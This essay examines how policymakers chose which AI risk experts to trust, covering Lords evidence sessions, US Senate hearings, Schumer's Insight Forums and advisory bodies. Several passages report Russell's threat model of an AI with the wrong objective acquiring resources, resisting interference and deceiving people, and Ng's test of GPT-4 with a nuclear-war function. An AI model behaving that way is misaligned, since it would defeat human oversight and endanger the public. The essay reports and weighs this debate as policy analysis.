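# How policymakers, journalists and funders chose which AI risk experts to trust, 2014–2024

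## What were officials asked to believe about AI risk, and why could they not check it themselves?

AI risk means the harms that artificial intelligence may cause, from unfair decisions by software already in use to human extinction. Between 2014 and 2024, the subject spread from a small circle of researchers and philosophers to legislators, journalists and philanthropic funders, mainly in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Few of them could test what they heard, so they had to decide whose word to act on, and well-qualified scientists told them different things.

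On 19 September 2023, the Communications and Digital Committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the UK Parliament, heard evidence for its inquiry into large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. According to the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), the Chair, Baroness Stowell, asked whether these models posed a limited risk or an existential one, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Phil Blunsom, a professor at Oxford and chief scientist of Cohere, a company that builds and sells language models, put them "in the limited risk space". Stuart Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, did not completely disagree about the models of the day. But he thought they were one piece of a future superintelligent system, a machine more capable than people, and he said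 research groups were making rapid progress on the missing pieces. Some of his colleagues thought humanity might have as little as five years to prepare. Russell was more conservative, but he could not say with any certainty that superintelligence would take more than 20 years.

Both witnesses held university posts in computer science. The members listening included a bishop and a former telecoms executive, and none of them did research on AI.

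### Four kinds of claim

The Chair's question bundled together claims that call for different sorts of evidence. What officials heard in these years falls into four kinds.

Claims about pace, such as Russell's remarks about five and 20 years, concern how fast AI would improve. Demis Hassabis, head of the AI company DeepMind, in effect made another when he told the BBC in 2015 that it was "much too early to think about regulation". *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage and Bryson, 2016) quoted his remark to dispute it. Anyone can check a claim about pace by waiting, provided the speaker has said what would count as the predicted advance.

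Claims about existing harms concern AI systems already in use that discriminate against people, invent facts or expose personal data. The House of Lords committee's final report, *Large Language Models and Generative AI* (2024), listed recruitment, credit scoring and predictive policing as areas where biased models might entrench discrimination. These claims are the easiest to test because an outsider can audit a system or collect cases.

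Claims about misuse concern what criminals, terrorists and hostile states would do with AI. Lyric Jain, who runs the counter-disinformation firm Logically, told the Lords that a campaign like Russia's in the 2016 US election, which had cost $10 million to $20 million, could now be repeated for about $1,000. Russell said US national security officials worried that AI would help terrorists make biological weapons. Testing such claims requires knowledge of attackers' plans and skills, much of which is secret. It also requires some care about what is being claimed, because a cheap propaganda campaign may not be effective.

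The most extreme claims are about control, chiefly that a sufficiently capable AI might pursue objectives its makers did not intend and that people might be unable to stop it. Conclusive evidence for the worst version of this scenario would come too late to act on, and another year without a catastrophe is only weak evidence against it.

In practice, these kinds of claim overlapped. The Lords committee judged it "almost certain" that existential risks would not materialise within three years and "highly likely" that they would not within ten. That is a judgement about control, but it relies on a view of how fast AI would advance.

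The main events of the period, for orientation:

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2014 | The philosopher Nick Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, on the dangers of machines that outthink people |
| 2014–2022 | Deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, comes to dominate AI research; in 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beats the Go champion Lee Sedol |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
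| 2023 | Researchers and executives sign open letters about AI risk; the US Senate holds a series of sessions on AI; the UK hosts the first AI Safety Summit |
| 2024 | The EU adopts its AI Act; California's legislature passes an AI safety bill and the governor vetoes it |

### Too few specialists, and no agreed test

Part of the difficulty was staffing. Brundage and Bryson found that the US government had little expertise, and that it was scattered across agencies. When drivers reported that Toyotas were accelerating on their own, for example, the Department of Transportation had to call in NASA to help examine the control systems. Industry also paid AI specialists far more than any government offered. Eight years later, Lord Knight described a similar gap among British legislators. In the debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and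 Digital Committee Report)* (2024), he told the Lords that the House had "a big problem of conscious incompetence" and left technology to "a small group of usual suspects".

Better staffing would have solved only part of this problem. Professor Dame Angela McLean, the UK government's Chief Scientific Adviser, told the Lords inquiry that scientists understood the warning signs of a pandemic well but had no agreed equivalent for catastrophic AI risk. She added that AI did not yet have tests comparable to even the first stage of a drug trial. OpenAI, itself a developer of the most advanced systems, described scientific measurement of their risks as "still nascent". With no agreed scale for AI risk, the committee used the one in the government's National Risk Register, on which "catastrophic" means more than 1,000 deaths. It had to treat existential risk separately because the scale did not reach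 that far. A capable team of engineers inside a ministry could have audited a hiring tool, but nobody had a method for measuring the chance of losing control of a future system.

### The novice and the two experts

The committee faced what Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, called the novice/2-expert problem, in which a layperson hears two putative experts contradict each other and has no opinions of their own in the field that they trust enough to decide who is right. Much of what the experts say is "esoteric", Goldman's term for claims whose truth the novice cannot judge. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that might still give the novice good reason to prefer one expert, and institutions used some version of all five on AI.

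Goldman began with the experts' arguments, which are the evidence a public hearing is designed to produce. A novice can seldom judge the premises but may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other answers none. Goldman thought this could be a fair sign of deeper knowledge, though he added that a polished speaker can give the same impression without it. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, is harsher and argues that well-prepared debaters should outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts also debate well. The Lords session offered little of even this weak evidence. The Chair warned the four witnesses that they would not all answer every question, put the existential question to Blunsom and then to Russell, and moved on to keep to time, so Blunsom had no turn to reply.

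The next resort is to count heads, as surveys of researchers and open letters invite people to do. Here Goldman offered a small piece of mathematics. Suppose expert X believes a hypothesis H, and a novice then learns that expert Y believes it too. By Bayes's rule, the joint evidence for H has the strength

P(X believes H | H true) / P(X believes H | H false) × P(Y believes H | X does, H true) / P(Y believes H | X does, H false).

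The second fraction is Y's contribution. If Y would follow X 80 per cent of the time whether or not H is true, the fraction equals one and Y's agreement adds no evidence, however reliable Y may be. If Y would agree 80 per cent of the time when X is right but only 40 per cent of the time when X is wrong, the fraction is two, and Y's agreement doubles the odds. Y's agreement therefore counts as evidence only if Y could have caught X's mistake. To apply this to AI, an official would have needed to know which worried researchers had reached their view through their own work and which had taken it from Bostrom's book. The official would also have needed to know which sceptics had examined the arguments and which had absorbed the habits of their field. Levy doubts that an outsider can ever tell, because scientists properly rely on one another all the time, and only insiders know how much reliance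 is too much. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, instead denies that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is true in general. If Coady is right, a long list of signatures deserves more weight than Goldman gave it, although its reader still has to know whose names belong on it.

Goldman's third kind of evidence is appraisal by other experts, including the degrees, posts and prizes that record it. This was probably the easiest test to apply, but for AI it often failed to distinguish between experts who disagreed. Blunsom and Russell were both professors of computer science. In the 2024 debate, Lord Strasburger challenged the committee's calm view of existential risk by citing Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who "has just been awarded a Nobel prize", according to Parallel Parliament. The prize honoured work on how neural networks learn, so it is strong evidence that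 Hinton understands them but much weaker evidence about what societies will do with them. Goldman thought credentials informative because they certify mastery of the methods and facts that a discipline regards as fundamental, but no discipline could certify this for AI risk. A novice can also ask a specialist to help weigh the others. The Lords committee did so, and Parallel Parliament records Baroness Stowell thanking Professor Mike Wooldridge in the same debate for his expert advice to the inquiry. But somebody then has to choose the adviser, and Levy regards that choice as the original problem repeated at a higher level.

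The fourth test is to look at experts' interests and biases. Goldman cited a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Declarations of interest, and a preference for academic witnesses over company ones, rest on the same idea. The test works best when one expert has something to gain and the other does not, but on AI almost everyone had something to gain. Blunsom's company sold language models, and Jain's sold protection against the disinformation he warned about. Researchers who studied catastrophic risk depended on funders who thought the risk serious, and Goldman had foreseen that a whole research community could overstate its evidence to outsiders to attract money. Even the direction of the bias was uncertain. The Lords committee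 noted that organisations might have interests in "emphasising or downplaying risk", and cited a newspaper article on how the British focus on apocalyptic scenarios helped business.

Goldman thought an expert's past record might be the novice's best evidence. A claim that only experts can judge today can become one that anyone can check later. Only an astronomer can say now whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone in the street will know. An expert who is repeatedly right in this way has earned some trust. Forecasting tournaments apply this method systematically. The method was weaker for AI because many of the claims officials cared about most could not yet be checked by 2024, and success with short-range questions may not carry over to long-range ones. Goldman also pointed out that jurors cannot look up a witness's record. A parliamentary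 inquiry has more opportunity to do so because it lasts for months and has a staff.

Goldman called his own conclusion "decidedly mixed", and Levy's is bleaker. Levy argues that people use these tests to extend trust from sources they already believe to new ones, and that the tests don't help someone who has no idea whom to believe. If he is right, two committees could apply the same five tests to the same witnesses and end up trusting different people, because they already believed different sources.

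### Who counts as an AI risk expert?

All five tests assume that the novice knows which field to consult, but for AI risk the choice of field was itself in dispute. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, described this problem in a blog post, *Is my view contrarian?* (2014). He expected that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, would most likely have extremely bad long-term effects, and he wanted to know whether the experts disagreed. A survey of the 100 most-cited AI authors suggested that they did, somewhat. But his impression was that such researchers knew current methods well and had rarely read or thought much about long-term consequences.

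The people who had studied the arguments were no safer to trust, and they had no standard credential. Muehlhauser, who thought himself a plausible member of the group, called them "scholastic experts", who knew the arguments but had no special record of predicting AI's effects or even nearer-term events in politics and technology. As far as he knew, none was a superforecaster, one of the generalists who had proved most accurate in tournaments run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. He also worried that AGI specialists may expect AGI too soon, because someone who thinks it remote is unlikely to build a career on it. He compared them to scholars of the arguments for God's existence, most of whom believed in God before they began.

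One commenter applied this last point to specialists in AI danger, arguing that the wider community of AI researchers should still have a say because people who do not believe in the danger do not spend their lives studying it. Another objected that children absorb religion at five, whereas nobody comes to fear AI without first meeting the arguments, though a third offered the *Terminator* films as a counterexample. The second commenter's objection weakens the comparison with religion, but the selection effect remains, because it only requires that people who are not persuaded by the arguments work on something else. When Muehlhauser could find no obviously trustworthy group, he stayed very uncertain, but an official drawing up a witness list does not have that option.

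At least four groups could claim to be experts on AI risk, and each was strongest on different questions. Machine-learning researchers knew what the systems could do and where they failed. Social scientists knew how to measure discrimination or the effects of propaganda. Forecasters had practice in assigning probabilities to events and being scored on them, and safety researchers had spent the most time on how control might fail. Many claims crossed these boundaries. Russell told the Lords that AI systems talking with hundreds of millions of people might gradually make Western countries and China more hostile to each other, until they fought a nuclear war without knowing why, which is a claim about international politics as much as about computing. Levy uses the term "epistemic trespassing" for experts passing judgment in a field outside their own competence, and this was hard to avoid when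 making any broad claim about AI risk.

The groups were also divided internally. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), Euan McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts and found more opposition to the field's standard views than expected, and more division on important questions than an outsider might infer. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that experts, too, were often sceptical of research on catastrophic risk, and that the online debate had started to become tribal, with "doomer" and "accelerationist" used as insults.

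### Being heard and being believed

Invitations, appointments, quotations and grants are visible, easily counted signs of trust, but they are better evidence of access than of belief. The Lords committee invited Russell and quoted him at length in its report, yet its view of existential risk was much closer to Blunsom's, and it hoped that concern about the subject would decline. In the same chapter, the committee seems to have listened to Russell on another matter. He had complained that developers tried to make AI systems safe after building them, when they should be building safe systems from the start, and the committee recommended that the government encourage systems that are "safe by design", with less reliance on "retrospective guardrails".

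Institutions also use experts for purposes other than finding out what is true. Thomas and Buckmaster's guide for Australian parliamentarians, *Expertise and public policy*, lists giving policymakers "an authoritative basis for legitimate decision making" as one use of expert knowledge. Someone who has already decided can want that basis too, and will look for an expert who agrees. Levy gives the example of the campaign against climate science, which recruited Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences. In debates about AI, the motive is usually harder to establish. When the Lords report came out, Baroness Stowell warned against missing opportunities "out of caution for far-off and improbable risks", in a statement that appears in Burges Salmon's *Large language models and generative AI House of Lords report*. She may have reached that view by weighing Russell's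 evidence against Blunsom's, or she may have held it before hearing either of them.

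## Whom did legislators call to testify?

An expert can testify in the US Senate only if a committee invites them, so the people who choose the witnesses decide much of what senators hear. In a checklist for committee staff, the Congressional Research Service (2009), which does research for Congress, advises them to pick a topic and then write the chair a memorandum covering the hearing's scope, expected outcome, possible witnesses and "political considerations". Staff then consult committee leaders, executive branch officials and people the Service calls "issue leaders". They often interview candidates before inviting anyone, according to the Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2017). A committee is therefore likely to know who is available and roughly what each person will say before it sends the invitations.

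The majority party runs this process, but Senate rules entitle minority members to call their own witnesses on at least one day of a hearing. They seldom have to invoke the rule, because the majority usually accepts some of the witnesses they propose after negotiation. The Finance Committee also directs its staff to seek a balance of views early in its hearings, as the Congressional Research Service notes, but practice varies. In an older guide to House hearings, the Service explains that committees sometimes try to hear every reasonable point of view and sometimes invite only witnesses with particular views.

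A select committee in the UK Parliament starts more openly, by publishing a call for written evidence that anyone may answer. Its staff, and any specialist adviser it has appointed, read the submissions. The members then choose whom to invite to give oral evidence, including some people who made submissions and others who did not.

For *How Are Politicians Informed?* (2022), Ban, Park and You assembled records of 74,082 U.S. congressional hearings and 755,540 witnesses between 1960 and 2018, or about ten witnesses per hearing. They report that different types of witness bring different amounts of analytical information, so a committee's mix of witnesses affects what it can learn. In *Hearings on the Hill*, they argue that partisanship and close competition for control of government shape the information legislators collect.

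Their data end before the main AI hearings, and party pressure on AI seems to have been weaker than usual. In November 2023 the Republican senator Todd Young said he was "frankly a little surprised" by how little senators disagreed about AI (Lazzaro 2023, *2023's most pleasant surprise*). With no party line to defend, staff probably had more freedom to choose witnesses by other cues, such as job title or fame.

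### From 2016 to 2023

In November 2016 a Senate Commerce subcommittee chaired by Ted Cruz held a hearing called "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence". Its witnesses came largely from computer science and included Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research; Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University; Steve Chien of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory; and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, then a nonprofit less than a year old. The following year the House of Lords appointed a committee to consider the economic, ethical and social implications of AI. It collected more than 200 written submissions and heard more than 50 witnesses. Neither the hearing nor the committee's inquiry was announced as being about catastrophic risk.

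By 2023 legislators were asking witnesses directly about catastrophe. Baroness Stowell, for example, asked Blunsom and Russell about existential risk. The US Senate held a session on "doomsday scenarios" as part of its closed AI forums, but it accounted for only 17 of the forums' 165 places. The rest went to sessions on subjects such as jobs, elections, copyright and defence.

### Six hearings, 21 witnesses

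A Senate Judiciary subcommittee held six hearings on "Oversight of AI" in 2023 and 2024, the most closely studied public hearings of the period. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed all six, which included 21 witnesses and 15 hours of recordings, and concluded that participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry".

The industry's share depends on whom one counts. Leach puts it at "ten of sixteen", but the paper's own appendix lists 21 people. Eight of them are labelled only "tech industry", including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Brad Smith of Microsoft. Three more have that label jointly with another. They are Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, both professors, and the AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell. Including them brings the total to 11, just over half. Adding Helen Toner and William Saunders, whom Leach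 lists as formerly of the industry, makes it 13, or 62 per cent. Of the other eight witnesses, three came from media companies and their trade associations, four were academics without a technology label, and one was a state official. "Overwhelmingly" is too strong a word if the industry had eight witnesses, and arguable if it had 13.

A witness's affiliation also didn't reliably predict what they would say. Bengio, whom Leach counts as partly industry, had signed a March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Russell, whom Leach counts as purely academic, had signed it too, yet at the hearings he also estimated that AGI would be worth $14 quadrillion or more.

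Leach mainly argues that senators took up three ideas from industry representatives: that AI's benefits will be enormous, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies must lead it to protect American values. Some of the evidence is persuasive. Altman told the first hearing that AI might one day help to cure cancer, but that current systems could not. At the second hearing the chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses", without the caveat. Leach also quotes William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia saying that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker using the same image. This example is weaker because Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker cannot have picked up the phrase from him. Leach quotes representative passages and does not count how often each idea came up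 or who raised it first. The study therefore shows that senators and companies shared these ideas, but is weaker evidence that senators got them from the companies' testimony.

Legislators discussed catastrophic risk most fully in July 2023, when the subcommittee called Amodei, Bengio and Russell to testify. In *AI Regulation*, Russell (2023) asked senators how people could keep power forever over "entities that will eventually become more powerful than us". Blumenthal appears to have accepted much of the premise, since he thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away. But he dismissed the pause that two of his three witnesses had called for, saying "I don't think it's going to happen."

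### Nine closed forums

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, thought ordinary committee hearings were inadequate for AI. Between September and December 2023, he hosted nine AI Insight Forums with Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young and fellow Democrat Martin Heinrich. All nine were closed to the press and the public. Miller (2023) recorded who attended in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*.

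| Forum | Date in 2023 | Subject | Guests | Who was there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 September | Opening session | 22 | About 60 per cent prominent figures from large technology companies |
| 2 | 24 October | Innovation | 21 | Investors, founders, academics, civil rights groups |
| 3 | 1 November | Workforce | 15 | Five union representatives, four from industry, three academics, three from think tanks |
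| 4 | 1 November | High-impact uses | 16 | Banks and software firms, alongside auditors and critics of AI |
| 5 | 8 November | Elections and democracy | 18 | State officials, online platforms, voting-rights groups |
| 6 | 8 November | Privacy and liability | 16 | Consumer and civil rights groups, lawyers, trade bodies |
| 7 | 29 November | Transparency and copyright | 19 | News, film and music bodies, unions, AI firms |
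| 8 | 6 December | Risk, alignment and doomsday scenarios | 17 | AI researchers, developers, investors, policy groups |
| 9 | 6 December | National security | 21 | Mostly defence and technology companies, former officials |

The organisers gave little public account of how they chose these people. The four senators issued the invitations, and Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, thanked his co-hosts' staffs for helping organise the eighth forum. He had said that "most of the leaders in the AI industry and some of the skeptics" had agreed to come to the first, according to VentureBeat's *Senate meeting with top AI leaders will be closed-door*. The lists suggest that the organisers looked for people with a stake in each subject. Unions came to discuss jobs, film studios to discuss copyright and arms companies to discuss defence. Inviting people with a stake is a reasonable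 way to learn how a bill would affect them, but it is less suited to a question such as whether AI could cause human extinction, where everyone has the same stake and only some people have studied the problem.

Of the 108 guests at the first six AI Insight Forums, Miller counted 44 from industry, nearly 40 from civil society (including think tanks and unions), and 14 from academia. The first forum was the most famous and one of the most lopsided. The German Marshall Fund's *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum* lists the algorithm auditor Deb Raji and the trade union leader Liz Shuler among the participants, so Lazzaro exaggerates in writing that only powerful technology executives were invited.

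The organisers reached beyond a small circle. Only two people, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO, a union federation, came to more than one forum. Some organisations sent different people to separate forums, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which sent two partners, and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, which sent three staff members. At least six of Leach's 21 witnesses from the public hearings, among them Altman, Bengio and Russell, also attended a forum.

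More than 65 senators attended the opening session with Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and other guests. Miller lists six senators at the doomsday session: the four hosts, Tammy Baldwin and Alex Padilla.

### The eighth forum

Schumer began that session by asking all 17 guests for their "p(doom)", slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. He also asked for their "p(hope)" and gave each guest thirty seconds or less to answer. One participant told Axios that the experience was "kind of surreal" and that answers varied widely or people declined to give one (*What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year*, 2023).

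Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a figure in the double digits. He told Miller that he did not care much about the exact number, since the odds of a coin flip (50 per cent), two heads in a row (25 per cent) and Russian roulette (about 17 per cent) were all unacceptable. Russell rejected the question. He called the danger "a decision problem" and said that people were deciding what would happen, not forecasting the weather. This is a fair objection to a single number, because two people who agree entirely about the technology could give different answers if one expects strong regulation and the other expects none.

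Several guests said zero. Russell told Miller that these answers "coincided almost perfectly" with having a financial interest, meaning working for AI companies or investing in them. He was "a little surprised" that senators discussing extreme risk had invited people with a reason to deny it. The individual answers are not public, so nobody outside the room can check the pattern. Russell was also a party to the argument. A financial interest could also give a guest reason to take severe risks seriously. One guest, Aleksander Mądry, was OpenAI's head of preparedness, and his job was to prepare for severe risks from the company's models.

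The written statements record the disagreement better than the numbers do. Guests could submit up to five pages, and the U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists statements from 15 of the 17 guests.

In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) based his case on how little people understand about how the systems work. Developers train large language models to imitate people, he wrote, so the models may absorb human-like goals, and nobody can tell what those goals are or when they will become active. A capable system with the wrong objective could acquire resources, resist interference and deceive people to achieve it. He wanted developers to prove to regulators that their systems were safe before releasing them, as makers of aircraft and medicines must.

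The longest reply to this position came from Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who runs the investment firm AI Fund. Ng, in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, said he could see no plausible path from AI to human extinction. He objected that most arguments for one amounted to "it could happen", and that nobody can prove a negative. He proposed breaking the catastrophe into steps and estimating each. For extinction within 100 years, he put the chance that a leading AI system goes rogue and adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity at less than 1 in 1,000, the chance that other AI systems fail to notice or stop it at less than 1 in 100, and the chance that it gains the means to kill everyone at less than 1 in 100. Multiplying the three upper limits gives

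1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000.

Ng called the calculation hypothetical and some of its assumptions debatable, but it lets critics see exactly where they disagree. If each step were ten times as likely, the result would be 1 in 10,000, a thousand times higher. Multiplying the figures is also valid only if the second and third are the chances given that the earlier steps have happened. An AI that could hide a lethal goal from its makers might also be unusually good at evading other systems and obtaining weapons. If so, estimates that look cautious separately would give too low a result when multiplied. The calculation also covers only one route to extinction.

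Ng had also run a small test, which he described a week later in *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them*. He gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, a function for starting a global nuclear war, told it to reduce carbon emissions and mentioned that humans were the main cause of them. He tried many versions of the prompt, but the model never used the function and instead chose measures such as a publicity campaign. The test shows directly how one 2023 model responded to one crude scenario, but it is weak evidence about the more capable systems that worried Russell and Bourgon.

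Ng took deliberate misuse more seriously and thought AI-assisted bioweapons deserved more study, but he expected AI's effect to be limited because of what computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up a step that takes 10 per cent of the work of making a weapon, at least 90 per cent of the work remains. The argument is sound, but its conclusion depends on how many steps AI can help with. Ng said he had seen no evidence of a large effect on the whole process.

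Other sceptics stressed the harm that acting on the fear could do. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, complained in *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023) that people who predicted the end of humanity offered "minimal or no data". He feared that their warnings would lead to rules that large companies could afford to follow but start-ups could not, and that restrictions on openly published AI software would make it less secure because fewer people would look for flaws. He also stated that recent advances had "solved" the problem of explaining how AI models reach their conclusions, but he cited no research to support this. Russell, in his statement for the same session, called the inner workings of these models a mystery. Senators could have settled this dispute about the current state of the science by asking specialists with no part in the debate.

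Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation compared fears of AI with the fear that CERN's Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. The comparison shows that experts can lend credibility to a remote danger. But physicists had well-tested theories with which to assess the collider, whereas Omaar (2023) acknowledged that research on AI safety was "still nascent". Omaar told senators that some experts warned of AGI while others dismissed the danger, and that policymakers were "unable to know which group is right". Omaar proposed an institute, modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, that would define AGI, watch for its arrival and plan a response.

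Janet Haven, who heads the research institute Data & Society, argued in *Written Statement* (2023) that the best way to address theoretical future risks was to deal with the ways AI was already hurting Americans. This approach would work well if both problems had the same remedies. Rules on audits and transparency might help with both, but a law against biased hiring software would do little about the loss of control that Russell described.

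Each camp also questioned the other's motives. Russell suspected that those who had answered zero were motivated by money. Ng wrote that large companies promoted fear to get rules that would keep out competitors, nonprofits to raise funds, and individuals to gain visibility and speakers' fees. Senators could not choose a side on these grounds without first deciding which side's interests distorted its judgment more.

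It was also hard for legislators to count independent opinions when one witness repeated another's estimate. Russell's statement in Washington included a figure for how cheap a campaign like Russia's in 2016 had become. The figure came from Lyric Jain's evidence to the House of Lords, given on the day Russell testified there, so anyone who heard it in both London and Washington had heard Jain's estimate twice.

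### The guest lists and the closed doors

Critics objected to the forums from the start. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who attended the first, called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent" for making law. Senators also could not ask questions there. The film-maker Justine Bateman pointed out that only one of the first 43 guests represented artists. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University who attended the fourth forum, welcomed the more diverse later guest lists but was unhappy that the most visible session had been unbalanced. Several people at the fourth forum told Miller that the head of Clearview AI, a controversial facial recognition company, got a notable amount of the time. Miller thought the ninth forum was perhaps the least balanced, with two civil society groups and one union among its 21 guests.

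The eighth forum also lasted only two hours, split evenly between risks and solutions, which left at most about seven minutes per guest. The six Judiciary hearings had about 43 minutes of recording per witness. In a hearing with three witnesses, a senator has time to ask why two of them disagree, which a round of thirty-second answers doesn't allow.

The organisers argued that privacy made people more honest. After the first forum, Schumer said in *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks* that a diverse group had talked to each other "unvarnished". Mike Capps, head of the AI company Howso and a guest at the seventh forum, told Lazzaro that without cameras no senator was trying to create a partisan moment for television. He found the senators' questions well informed and saw around 80 staff members taking notes. Staff draft the bills, so their presence may have mattered more than the absence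 of some senators. Senator Cynthia Lummis, who had expected the first forum to be a "nothingburger", said afterwards that she had learned a lot.

Schumer's impression of expert opinion after the doomsday session depended partly on who was invited. He told reporters that some participants had been less alarmed about catastrophic risks than he expected, according to Axios. But four Senate offices had picked the 17 participants to cover a range of interests, not to be a representative sample of experts. Two more investors or two more safety researchers could have left him with a different impression. Because the session was closed, later committees also could not look up who had given a probability of zero and who had said 20 per cent before deciding whom to invite again.

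## How did governments choose their own advisers and staff?

Governments mostly found their AI advisers, who may help to shape policy for years, in one of four ways. They consulted anyone who came forward, filled committee seats by open call or by statute, recruited people directly, or asked other countries for nominations.

| Body | Places | Who chose | Pool | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House consultation, 2016 | No limit | Participants chose themselves | The public | More than 2,000 people at workshops; 161 written responses |
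| EU High-Level Expert Group, 2018 | 52 | A department of the European Commission | Nearly 500 applications | Half from companies and trade associations |
| US National Security Commission on AI, 2018 | 15 | Two cabinet departments and 12 members of Congress | At the appointers' discretion | Five from large technology companies; the rest investors, former officials and research leaders |
| UK Frontier AI Taskforce advisory board, 2023 | 7 | The government | At its discretion | Two AI researchers, three security officials, a doctor and a technology investor |
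| UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, 2023 | 39 | The Secretary-General | More than 2,000 nominations | Officials, executives, academics and campaigners from every region |
| Advisory panel of the international scientific report on AI safety, 2024 | 32 | 30 countries, the EU and the UN | At each nominator's discretion | Mostly academics and officials |

### Consultation: the White House in 2016

In May 2016 the Obama administration set up a subcommittee on machine learning and AI. Its co-chairs were Ed Felten, a computer scientist and then deputy US chief technology officer, and Michael Garris of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Over the next two months, White House staff held five public workshops with universities and professional associations, including one in Pittsburgh on safety and control. They also invited written comments. A consultation like this draws people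 who have the interest and time to take part, so officials chose between experts later, when they decided which views to adopt in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

In its 2016 report, the Council wrote that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", partly because it expected the technology to be far off. It agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away, and the covering letter called human-level machines "very unlikely" within 20 years. But a footnote gave the range of expert opinion as 2030 to centuries away. Since 2030 was only 14 years away, the consensus left out some of the experts in the footnote. The report did not identify the private-sector experts or explain how anyone had established their views.

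The Council also made a practical argument that the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It should deal with the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems, and fund research on long-term problems. This argument appeals to officials because it spares them from deciding which experts are right. It stops working once one camp wants a measure that the other thinks harmful, such as the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 open letter. How long the argument would hold therefore depended on how fast AI advanced, and for that the Council relied on its forecast.

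Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, thought the Council had been too timid. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (Hibbard, 2016), he mocked a passage that likened the promise of AI to advances in mobile computing. He suspected that White House staff knew better but did not want to alarm the public. For that comparison, the Council had cited a primer by Frank Chen of Andreessen Horowitz, Martin Casado's firm.

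The Council also reported a "general consensus" among commenters that broad regulation of AI would be inadvisable. This fairly summarized the views of the 161 who volunteered comments, but a consultation gives officials little idea of who stayed silent. It also doesn't show whether those who agreed had reached their views independently, which by Goldman's arithmetic determines how much weight their agreement deserves.

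### Open call: the EU's expert group

In 2018 the European Commission wanted a standing group to draft ethics guidelines for AI and recommend policy. Its *Call for Applications for the Selection of Members* offered up to 30 places and gave applicants a month to apply. People could apply as independent individuals, as representatives of a shared interest, or on behalf of an organisation. Everyone had to show relevant competence, but the relevant fields ranged from AI to law, philosophy, neuroscience and the arts. For organisations, the Commission also considered the "hierarchical level" of their proposed representative, which favoured senior people over those who did the technical work. Only the independent individuals had to declare their interests.

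The European Commission appointed 52 people to its expert group on AI, roughly one applicant in ten, according to *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018). In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta counted 23 members from companies and three from industry associations, against ten from organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights and only four experts in ethics. EUobserver also counted 26 business representatives in *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022), but out of 56 members, with only six from civil society. Internal documents showed that the Commission had first planned to include fewer companies and more civil society groups.

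Thibault Weber, who represented Europe's trade unions in the group, complained to EUobserver that "we don't even know the criteria". The call had published them, but they were broad enough to justify many different groups of 52, and Weber could not know how officials had ranked qualified applicants. Weber's confederation got a seat only because one of its member unions gave one up.

The group's mix of members affected what it could agree on. It had asked Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to draw up "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Their list included the scoring of citizens and research on autonomous weapons. According to Metzinger, industry members threatened to leave unless the word "non-negotiable" was deleted, and the group's chair, the former Nokia executive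 Pekka Ala-Pietilä, told him to remove it. In slides for an event at the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019) called the guidelines "strongly industry-dominated". He accused companies of "ethics washing", which he described to Times Higher Education as cultivating ethical debate to delay or avoid regulation.

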